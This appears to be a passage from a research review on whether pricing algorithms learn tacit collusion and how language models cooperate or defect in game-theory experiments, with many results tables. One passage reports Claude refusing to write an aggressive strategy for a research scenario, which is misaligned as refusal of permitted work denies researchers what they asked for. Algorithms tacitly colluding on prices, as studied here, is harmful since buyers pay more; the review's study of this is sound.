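The researchers forced one firm to undercut the other to find out why neither did so on its own. Suppose both firms have settled on 1.78, the most common shared price. One firm is made to cut its price for one period, while the other follows its learned strategy. In the next period, the other firm cuts its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. The first firm earns 3–4% less discounted profit than if it had kept its price at 1.78. Across the starting prices and price cuts tested, the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

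After a small price cut, both firms charged even less before their prices recovered. Prices that were only drifting back to their resting point wouldn't fall further first, so the pattern looks more like punishment. Grim trigger never appeared, which is consistent with the analysis by Geng and colleagues, where it is unstable under exploration.

For comparison, learners without memory can't respond to the last prices, so they face the same one-shot game in every period. The price list doesn't contain the exact competitive price, and rounding up to the next price on it already gives a profit gain of about 12%. The gain of these learners was only slightly higher. Learners with memory but little concern for the future also priced fairly competitively, with a gain of 16% at a discount factor of γ = 0.35. The gain rose slightly as γ fell further, which repeated-game theory doesn't predict. Calvano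 and colleagues think a lower γ also changes how quickly new rewards replace old estimates.

The memoryless learners explored widely before they settled, and they mostly avoided the false cooperative resting point of the one-shot donation game.

Collusion weakened but didn't disappear with more firms. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four, although the algorithms also explored each entry in their larger tables less. The biggest obstacle to collusion was a firm that entered and left at random. The gain then fell below 60%, both firms played best replies in fewer than 10% of runs, and a sizeable share of price cuts became profitable.

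Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated Q-learners that take turns setting prices and respond only to the rival's current price. With few prices to choose from, they often reached collusive equilibria that relied on punishment. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which prices drifted down and then jumped up again. Average prices in these cycles were above the competitive level, but the cycles were generally not equilibria.

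### Whether a firm would wait that long

Den Boer and colleagues argue that these results give competition authorities no immediate reason for alarm. Their first objection concerns the speed of learning in the two-price game. While a rival sets many of its prices at random, rewarding or punishing it has little effect, so no collusive equilibrium exists. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium at γ = 0.95 only when the exploration rate falls below about 0.29.

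Two firms that have learned to charge the low price can move to the high price only if both happen to try it in the same period. This has to happen often enough for both to start preferring the high price at about the same time. If only one firm changes its preference, it loses money and is likely to change back. Meanwhile, the chance that both try the high price together keeps shrinking. In the main simulation, it fell from about 2% per period when win-stay, lose-shift first became an equilibrium to less than 0.01% by period 40,000.

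Reducing exploration sooner doesn't solve the problem. The exploration rate after t periods is e^(−βt), so exploration fades faster when β is larger. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

| β | Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium at period | Runs ending in win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
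| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |

Another objection is that the profits arrive too late to matter. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that at γ = 0.95, profits earned after period 165 make up less than 0.1% of a firm's total discounted profit. During those 165 periods, the learners in Calvano and colleagues' simulations still choose nearly every price at random. They earn more than competitive profits then only because most of the prices on their list are above the competitive price. If the list were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn over a fifth less than competitive pricing.

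The 165-period figure depends heavily on γ. If a period lasts an hour, γ = 0.95 makes profit a day from now worth only 29% of profit today, which is far too impatient for a real firm. For period 400,000 to matter by the same standard, γ would have to be about 0.99998. Profit a year away would then be worth about 84% of profit now, which is much more realistic. But Q-learning works poorly with such a high γ. In the two-price simulations, the share of runs that reached a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as γ approached 1, even when exploration faded ten times more slowly. Den Boer and colleagues suggest that the estimates then have to rise too far from their starting values. So even a firm patient enough to wait would probably not benefit from waiting with this algorithm.

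They also ask why a rival would choose Q-learning, and test it against Exp3, a standard algorithm that does not use the rival's past prices and gradually chooses the most profitable prices more often. The table shows profit gains at γ = 0.9999 on the 0–100% scale, but discounted over the whole period that matters to the firm. Each cell lists the row firm's gain first.

| | Other uses Q-learning | Other uses Exp3 |
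|---|---|---|
| Use Q-learning | 49%, 49% | 26%, 62% |
| Use Exp3 | 62%, 26% | 37%, 37% |

The choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning whatever the other firm uses, but both firms earn more if they both use Q-learning than if they both use Exp3. All the gains are positive because the price list is high, so positive gains aren't evidence of collusion.

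The two Q-learners also start at the same moment with the same settings, and their starting estimates require knowledge of profits that a firm wouldn't have. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) reports that when agents have different settings, it is hard for all of them to earn supracompetitive profits. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that so much synchronisation suggests firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. It concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective".

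Learners that take a long time to cooperate lose reward in the meantime, even if they eventually do. Grondin and colleagues trained Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with several rates of exploration. After a million rounds, an agent whose exploration faded quickly had earned about 17% more total reward than one that explored for longer, although only the second agent converged to the best outcome.

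### A faster algorithm

Calvano and colleagues had suggested that more advanced algorithms might learn to collude sooner. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested this in the same simulated market with soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks. A Q-learner that tries a price of 1.60 learns nothing about 1.61, whereas a neural network also adjusts its estimates for nearby prices. It can also learn from batches of stored experience instead of just the latest period. Soft actor-critic learns where to explore too, so it can vary its prices more when the best response is uncertain. It maximises average profit per period, so γ does not have to be chosen.

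In 100 runs of 50,000 periods, prices first fell and then rose. Frick then repeated the forced price cut for each firm. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%. In those cases, the other firm punished the cut for one period, and the two then raised their prices step by step, each matching the other. Most of these punishments also deterred longer cuts, since 83% of the cuts that were unprofitable for one period remained so when the firm repeated them for five periods.

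This is faster, but the collusion was weaker and less reliable than in the Q-learning experiment. The average profit gain was about 30%, compared with 85% for Q-learning. Frick estimates the gain from random pricing at about 40%, and only about one run in ten exceeded 50%. Deep reinforcement learning is often unstable, and its results vary widely from run to run.

The 36% figure is an imperfect measure of how much collusion the programs had learned, because a firm that already charges nearly the competitive price has little to gain from a cut, whether or not its rival would punish it. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of price cuts were already unprofitable. The share fell to 29% at 30,000 periods before rising again. The runs that combined higher prices with a clear punishment are stronger evidence of collusion. On the other hand, many of the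 failures to deter a cut were narrow, since a profitable cut typically gained the firm only a few hundredths of a percent.

Adding firms made the task harder. With three firms, the average profit gain was about 25%, and 30% of runs reached equilibrium. With four firms, punishments took about 100,000 periods to make a sizeable share of price cuts unprofitable.

Frick also tried PPO, the algorithm that Morri and colleagues used for their selfish learners. It raised prices fastest, reaching profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods. But it charged high prices whatever its rival did, so a rival could have undercut it without being punished.

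### From periods to years

At one price an hour, roughly the pace Frick gives for the German petrol market, a million periods take about 114 years and 50,000 take almost six. The table shows how much these times depend on the length of a period.

| Periods | One price an hour | One price a minute | One price a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (Q-learning) | 114 years | 1.9 years | 12 days |
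| 50,000 (soft actor-critic) | 5.7 years | 35 days | 14 hours |
| 5,000 (PPO) | 7 months | 3.5 days | 83 minutes |

Pricing algorithms learn slowly in a real market because a firm has to wait for customers to see each price and decide whether to buy. A computer that is 1,000 times faster can calculate the next price sooner, but it can't shorten that wait. Calvano and colleagues needed only a few seconds of computing time for each simulated run because a formula immediately gave the learners their sales at any pair of prices.

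Changing prices more often helps only if each period still provides enough evidence. Suppose a shop has 30 customers an hour. With hourly prices, it learns from about 30 decisions per price. If it changes the price every minute, most periods pass without a customer, so it needs many more periods to tell a good price from a bad one.

Financial markets have much shorter periods, and Calvano and colleagues note that millions of interactions could take place there within days or hours. But supply and demand work differently there, so Calvano and colleagues' results don't carry over directly.

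Firms could avoid most of the wait by training the program in a simulator, where a fast computer can run a million periods in seconds, and then using the trained program in the real market. Den Boer and colleagues object that the simulator would need to model how customers respond to prices, which a firm can learn only from real customers. Board games can be simulated without such data because their rules are known in advance.

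The other difficulty is that a program learns to coordinate with a particular partner. Calvano and colleagues paired learners that had settled with new partners and turned exploration off. The average profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered quickly, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, at a somewhat lower gain. Training in advance saves a lot of time, but if each period lasts an hour, a tenth of a million periods is still more than 11 years.

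Two firms could avoid learning from scratch by buying the same pretrained program from one supplier. Grondin and colleagues point out that this might produce a collusive equilibrium, but they also note that the US Federal Trade Commission has argued that existing law already covers such arrangements.

Collusion can also affect prices before the algorithms finish learning. Long before strategies settled in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, profits had risen above the level that random exploration alone would explain. The Q-learning times in the table therefore show how long strategies took to stabilize, and buyers may be harmed sooner.

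All of these learners start with no information about prices. A language model that sets prices would start with what it learned about markets and competitors from its training text, and it could also learn in context. The number of periods a Q-learner takes to raise its prices therefore doesn't indicate how quickly a language model would do so.

### Reciprocity or incomplete learning

High prices can come from reciprocity, where each firm keeps its price up because the other would respond to a cut, or from incomplete learning, where a firm could profit by undercutting but hasn't discovered this. Buyers pay the same in both cases, but the cause affects how long the high prices are likely to last. If the cause is incomplete learning, a better algorithm or more training could end them by leading a firm to discover the profitable cut.

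High prices are clearly not collusion when the learners that set them have no memory. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which Q-learners kept prices high even though the setting made collusion impossible. Those learners updated only their estimate for the price they had just charged. When they also calculated what the other prices would have earned and updated all their estimates at once, prices typically fell to the competitive level.

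When learners have memory, testing them with a forced price cut can mislead researchers. Den Boer and colleagues give an example with two firms and two prices. Both firms charge the high price unless firm A undercut firm B in the previous period, in which case both charge the low price. If a researcher forces A to cut its price once, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A loses from the cut if γ is above 0.27, so the test appears to reveal a punishment.

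But A never responds when B undercuts it, so B could charge the low price forever and earn 36.8 per period instead of 33.8. These strategies aren't an equilibrium, and the high prices last only because B hasn't learned to exploit A. Testing both firms would show this. Den Boer and colleagues also recommend testing permanent price changes, including increases.

Researchers can read a program's entire strategy, which allows a more direct test. Calvano and colleagues calculated the best reply to each learner's final strategy and compared it with what its rival did. In about half of the 1,000 runs, both firms were playing best replies at the prices they had reached, and the average profit gain in those runs was again 85%. Undercutting at such high prices would raise a firm's immediate profit, so it can be unprofitable overall only if the rival's response cancels that gain, which means those runs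 show reciprocity.

The other runs are harder to classify. The firms lost only about 0.2% on average by not playing best replies, so they were close to an equilibrium, but den Boer and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove their strategies punish price cuts. In their own two-price simulations, about 43% of runs ended in grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift, but both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so punishment strategies that are best replies to each other can't account for all of the high prices.

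An algorithm that cuts its price after a rival undercuts it may not be punishing the undercutting. Pai and colleagues report a finding by Epivent and Lambin that Q-learners in this market also cut their prices after a rival raises its price. A rival's price increase brings the learner more customers, so punishing it does nothing to deter undercutting. The learners may be responding to any unfamiliar pair of prices by going low and then returning to familiar ones. This response can still help keep prices high by making a price cut unprofitable, but it also discourages a firm from raising its price first.

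## Language models in one-shot and repeated games

### What the experiments measure

In these experiments, a trained language model reads the rules and payoffs of a game in a prompt and writes its move. In a repeated game, each new prompt also contains a record of earlier rounds. The model's parameters stay fixed, so any change in its play between rounds is in-context learning. A one-shot game has no earlier rounds to learn from, so the experiment measures only how one model responds to one description of the game.

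A change of move is weak evidence that a model has worked out how its partner plays, because a model that always plays tit-for-tat also changes its move whenever its partner does.

The results also depend on which models researchers test, and early models often cooperated more than people do. In a 2023 experiment by Brookins and DeBacker, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, nearly twice the human rate (cited in Tonini and Galke, 2025, *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*). Fontana, Pierri and Aiello found that early models forgave more and retaliated less than people in the repeated game (cited in Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *CoopEval*).

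### Recent models in a single round

CoopEval compares six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompt tells each model to maximise its own points. The models play four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** This is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep or contribute 1 point. The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own point.
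- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Naming 4 against a 5 therefore earns 6 instead of 5, and the same reasoning then leads down to 2.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest 4 more points with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to split the proceeds. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second splits, and both get 4 if neither does. Investing pays if the partner splits, but a selfish partner never will.

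In a single round, the recent models defected almost every time in all four games. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Reasoning at the time of play can't fully explain the recent models' defection, because Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning also defected. Earlier studies had linked defection to models trained to reason before they answer.

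In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) reran the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with nine models, most of them newer. Again, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Tewolde and Conitzer worked on both studies, so this isn't a fully independent check.

### Mechanisms that could support cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. They prove that repetition, a full reputation record, mediators and contracts can each make the cooperative outcome an equilibrium. The results for repetition and reputation assume that another round is likely enough. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the proof, like the folk theorem, doesn't determine which outcome real players will reach.

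The table rescales the average payoffs in each game so that 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% |
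| Mediator | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% |

In the trust column, the average payoff depends entirely on whether the first player invests, because splitting the proceeds only moves points from one player to the other. A high score therefore doesn't show that the second player split anything.

In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point. If the partner responds with just three rounds of defection, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points. Cooperation should therefore be easy to sustain, and in this game it mostly was. But in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round.

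Changing the chance of another round to 70% or 90% made little difference in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is consistent with the theory, because grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any chance above c/b, which is 50% here. A test with a chance below 50% would better show whether the models take future rounds into account.

The matches lasted 15 rounds, and later rounds counted for less. The Q-learners in the pricing simulations needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on high prices. Language models can cooperate much sooner because they don't have to discover reciprocity during the game.

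**Reputation.** Here partners changed every round, so only others who saw a player's record could reward its conduct. The proof uses a rule called standing, under which a player loses its good reputation only by defecting against someone who has one. To apply this rule, players need to know whom a partner defected against and what that player had done before. The fuller record lowered cooperation from 32% to 23%, although this information should have raised it.

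The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter record, cooperation fell from 54% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, though the theory suggests it should rise. Tewolde and colleagues think the models may have trouble using long histories.

A **mediator** is a third party that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing alone. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, which is what a selfish player would do anyway.

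The models designed the mediators and voted on which to use. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. Much of the remaining shortfall came from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate even when the winning design was sound.

**Contracts.** A contract attaches payments to actions and takes effect only if all players sign it. Suppose each player who cooperates receives 2 points from the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does, so both players do better by cooperating. Contracts are the most direct and most successful of the mechanisms, but unlike repetition, they need an outside enforcer to make sure the payments are made.

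Models differed widely around these averages, and the study ran each combination of players only three times. Tewolde and colleagues also used the replicator equation to shift the mix of models towards those that earned more. Cooperation then rose to 99% or more with repetition, mediators or contracts, and fell to 2% without a mechanism.

### Knowing that the partner is similar

When copies of one model play each other, each has reason to expect the other to make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues tested this by telling models how similar they were to their partner, from 0% to 100%, before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

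Suppose two players are about to cooperate, and one considers defecting. It believes that its partner will make the same switch with probability s and will otherwise cooperate. In the donation game, defecting is then worth (1 − s)b on average, and cooperating is worth b − c. Cooperating is better if

s > c/b

This is the same ratio as in the grim trigger threshold, with similarity replacing the discount factor. With b = 2 and c = 1, a similarity above 50% is enough.

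The argument is controversial because it relies on evidential decision theory, which treats a player's own choice as evidence about the partner's. Causal decision theorists reply that the choice doesn't affect what the partner does, so defecting earns 1 point more, even against an exact copy.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, but it never cooperated above that level. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every level.

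High scores led some models to cooperate even when the scores were meaningless. In one test, the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B largely ignored it, though they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. GPT-5.4 mini, the fifth model tested, defected as it had before.

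Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. When the score measured agreement on a difficult expert exam, the models cooperated about 2% of the time. When the models judged their own similarity from each other's answers and explanations on the same exam, they cooperated about 62% of the time, because they judged themselves far more alike than their answers were. A partner that did not share this judgment could exploit them.

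### Contributing whatever the risk

The evidence so far concerns whether models cooperate. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they do so for reasons connected to the payoffs. In the game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability p.

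If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p). These payoffs are equal at p = 1/2, so a group that maximises its average payoff should contribute nothing below that risk and exactly 120 in total above it. Nobody contributing is still an equilibrium at high risk, because no player can reach the target alone.

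The table shows the results when six copies of one model played together. The last two columns cover 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1, and the highest possible average payoff across these levels is 25.5.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
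| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The phrase in the title is based mainly on how little the contributions changed with risk. All the models except Grok gave roughly an equal share at every positive risk, and their average contributions below and above 50% risk differed by at most 0.2 units. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

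Strong risk aversion could explain why a player contributes even at low risk, since a catastrophe would leave it with nothing. But four of the five models also contributed at zero risk, which risk aversion can't explain, because contributing then costs the player money and helps nobody.

Play that looked cooperative could also fail badly. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 per round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, which left its groups just short of the target. Grok's groups kept contributing long after the target was safe. When one Qwen3-235B player joined five Gemini players, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, although all-Gemini groups never failed.

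Huynh and colleagues also paired each model with five scripted partners. The models did adapt to these partners, but often in the wrong way or only partly. Across games with partners who always gave a fixed amount, the partners' behaviour accounted for 69–92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, and risk accounted for at most 5%. For a player that always chose the best response, risk would have accounted for half of the variation.

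The clearest test came after the result was settled, when further payments could not change it. With partners who always gave 4, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna paid about 1 unit or less after that point, while Qwen3-235B paid 8.1 and Grok 16.2. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of this waste. The phrase "without adaptation" therefore fits the models' response to risk better than their response to partners.

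Selection among these models could favour failure or success, depending on the conditions. In a simulated population of six, it favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute less than the others in its group. With 30 players and a risk of 50% or 90%, it favoured Gemini, which contributed an equal share.

### Adding a rival group

Efferson and colleagues have argued that, in people, repeated interaction and competition between groups sustain cooperation better together than either does alone. Tonini and Galke tested this idea with three small open models. Six copies of one model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in three tournaments. In the first, everyone played everyone, without teams. In the other two, the copies were split into two teams of three. They played only the rival team in the second tournament, and both teammates and rivals in the third. The table shows how often they cooperated.

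| Model | Repetition only | Rival team only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most when they faced both teammates and rivals, and most of the increase in cooperation came from games between teammates. Cogito, the third model, cooperated most when it faced only rivals. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so Tonini and Galke doubt that its behaviour was strategic.

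The change in instructions is a simpler possible explanation than competition. Players were told to seek the highest personal score in the first tournament, and the highest group and personal score in the third. A player trying to raise its group's total does better by cooperating with a teammate whatever the teammate does: the team gets 6 instead of 5 if the teammate cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if it defects. Such a player no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma. Tonini and Galke did not run a tournament with teams and a group goal but no rivals, which would have separated the two explanations.

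On first moves, when players didn't know who their opponent was, Qwen3 and Phi-4 again cooperated most in the combined tournament, at 39% and 43%. That could reflect the same goal, because two of a player's five possible opponents were teammates. A smaller uncertainty is that the payoff table in the paper doesn't match the payoffs in the prompt, although both describe a prisoner's dilemma.

### Games the models have read about

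The prisoner's dilemma is so widely discussed that a model may repeat an answer from its training data instead of working out the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues left out the names of the games and called the actions A0 and A1, but this didn't disguise the games. In a sample reply, Gemini 3 Flash identified the payoffs as a classic prisoner's dilemma before calculating which action earned more.

Unfamiliar games are a better check on whether models are repeating memorised answers. Tewolde and colleagues knew of no earlier tests of AI agents on the traveler's dilemma or this version of the trust game, and recent models defected in those too. Kundu and colleagues also changed the payoffs, and the models' responses to similarity mostly shifted in the direction the researchers' theory predicted, whereas memorised answers would have stayed the same.

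Habits from training may explain how models played the collective-risk game. Almost every Gemini player contributed exactly 2 in every round, and Gemini still did so when Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split. Even without those phrases, it could easily have calculated the equal share from the target. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may fall back on an equal split as an obvious solution, although their data can't confirm this.

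### Changes of wording

An experiment with a single prompt can't separate the effect of the game from the effect of its description. Huynh and colleagues therefore reworded their prompt twice, replaced loaded terms such as "disaster" and "climate account", and removed the random variation from the models' output. Average contributions barely changed for four models, but Grok's fell from 35.1 to 20.6 under one rewording.

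Removing the hint about equal shares had a larger effect on some models. Qwen3-235B's contributions rose from 18.4 units to 34.7, so its groups reached the target but contributed far more than they needed to. Changes in wording therefore affected how much the models contributed more than their tendency to contribute, and how often groups missed the target depended heavily on the prompt.

Models' responses to similarity signals also depend on wording. Some models cooperated less when Kundu and colleagues described the similarity score as a measure of difference. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. Claude Haiku oddly went back to defecting at high similarity, but not when the prompt said the score came from a test.

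Tonini and Galke used neutral action names but did not test other phrasings. CoopEval uses one standard format for all its games, so that format may partly explain why the results agree across games. The evidence for one-shot defection is stronger than the evidence for the exact ranking of the mechanisms, because models defected in four games and a second set of models also defected in the prisoner's dilemma.

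### Whether the models pursue the stated payoffs

Game theory assumes that payoffs include everything a player cares about, but a model might aim for something outside the stated payoffs, such as fairness or what the user seems to want. CoopEval addresses this by telling models to maximise their own points. Its results therefore show how models play with a selfish goal, and they may not apply when an owner gives them a different goal or none.

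Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons models wrote before moving. The most common reasons were self-interest and equilibrium, even when the models cooperated. Such reasons are only indirect evidence of why a model made a move. When Huynh and colleagues asked which of two strategies had the higher average payoff, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but the models' contributions stayed almost the same.

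A more direct control changes the goal and leaves the payoffs alone. The original prompt in the collective-risk game gave players no goal. Huynh and colleagues added an opening telling each player that only its own final cash mattered. The table shows average contributions, all with neutral wording.

| Model | No goal, zero risk | Selfish goal, zero risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
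|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

At zero risk, the selfish goal almost eliminated contributions from Claude and Gemini and greatly reduced those from Qwen3-235B. Without that goal, these models were evidently not trying to maximize the stated payoffs. This also helps reconcile the collective-risk results with CoopEval, where every prompt contained a selfish goal and recent models defected when no mechanism made it in their interest to cooperate.

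But even with the goal, most models didn't respond to the size of the risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed a small amount at 10% risk and an equal share at 90%. Claude and Gemini gave an equal share at both, which a very risk-averse player might also do. Huynh and colleagues tested only one phrasing of the goal, and only in groups of identical models. They also didn't test an instruction to maximise the group's payoff, so the drop at zero risk could come from having any explicit goal or from having a selfish one.

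## Tournaments and evolving populations of language models

### Axelrod's tournaments and their successors

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which every program played every other. Tit-for-tat had the highest total score in both, ahead of much more elaborate programs. It never scores more than its partner in a match, because it defects only after its partner has defected. It won because it reached mutual cooperation with many partners and lost little to the others. Axelrod also modeled evolution by calculating what would happen if programs with higher scores made up a larger share of each new tournament.

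Researchers who rerun these tournaments with language models commonly keep Axelrod's payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and because these gains differ, this prisoner's dilemma is not a donation game.

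A language model can enter a tournament by choosing each move during the match or by writing a complete strategy beforehand for a computer to carry out. Choosing each move lets the model adapt but requires a new call to it every round. A prewritten strategy can play 1,000 rounds with very little computation, and its owner can inspect it before using it, but it can't respond to anything the model didn't foresee. In an evolving population, researchers copy the successful entries into the next generation and remove others.

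*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) closely follows Axelrod's original tournament format. Models played against 240 classical strategies and scored at least as well as the best of them. They were usually "nice", meaning they didn't defect first, and they retaliated but also forgave. When an opponent switched strategies during a match, the models responded within a few rounds. The paper compares this favourably with human adaptability, but tit-for-tat would usually respond just as quickly. The scores also depend on the mix of opponents, since a reciprocator scores highest when many of them are willing to cooperate.

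### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies in ordinary language. They asked each model for 25 strategies for each of three "attitudes" (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). GPT-4o then turned both models' strategies into Python code, which the researchers checked by hand.

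They repeated this with three styles of prompt:

- **Default** explains the game and asks for a strategy.
- **Refine** also asks the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it.
- **Prose** describes a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, without the language of game theory. The model plans for that situation and then adapts its plan to the game.

In one early Prose scenario, academics could share or hide their findings. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

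The cooperative and neutral strategies were similar. Most cooperated in the first round and then roughly followed tit-for-tat, so they cooperated with each other in nearly every round. Aggressive strategies usually defected in the first round. The table shows the average payoff per round to the attitude in each row, for GPT-4o with the Default prompt.

| | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Against aggressive |
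|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Aggressive | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.81 |

Willis and colleagues applied selection with a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population. Each of 12 players has an attitude and draws one of that attitude's 25 programs at random for each match. Everyone plays everyone else for 1,000 rounds. The computer then picks one player to copy, with probability proportional to total payoff, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until all 12 players have the same attitude. If attitudes had no effect on payoffs, each attitude's probability of taking over would equal its starting share of the population.

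With four players of each attitude, an aggressive player averages 2.08 per round under the payoffs in the table, and a cooperative player averages 2.47. Aggression took over in 14% of 100 runs, well below the 33% expected by chance. With eight aggressive players and two of each other attitude, all three attitudes average 1.94, so selection favours none of them. Aggression took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share of 67%.

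Aggression is evolutionarily stable in this example because aggressive players earn 1.81 against each other, while players with other attitudes earn 1.55 against them. A few cooperators therefore can't invade, although cooperators do better once they make up more than about a third of the population. Claude's aggressive strategies were less effective, taking over in 4% of the balanced runs and 36% of the runs that started with an aggressive majority.

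The Refine prompt raised the payoffs of aggressive strategies, mainly because the rewritten strategies cooperated more. With GPT-4o, aggressive strategies no longer did better than the others against aggressive opponents, so aggression was no longer stable. Yet aggression took over in 19% of balanced runs, slightly more than before, because the payoff gap between attitudes had shrunk and left more of the outcome to chance.

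### The same test on newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Gemini models, 3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. Both studies used 500 runs per condition. The table shows the share of runs in which aggression took over, averaged over all combinations of model and prompt. In the noisy conditions, 10% of moves flip by accident.

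| | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
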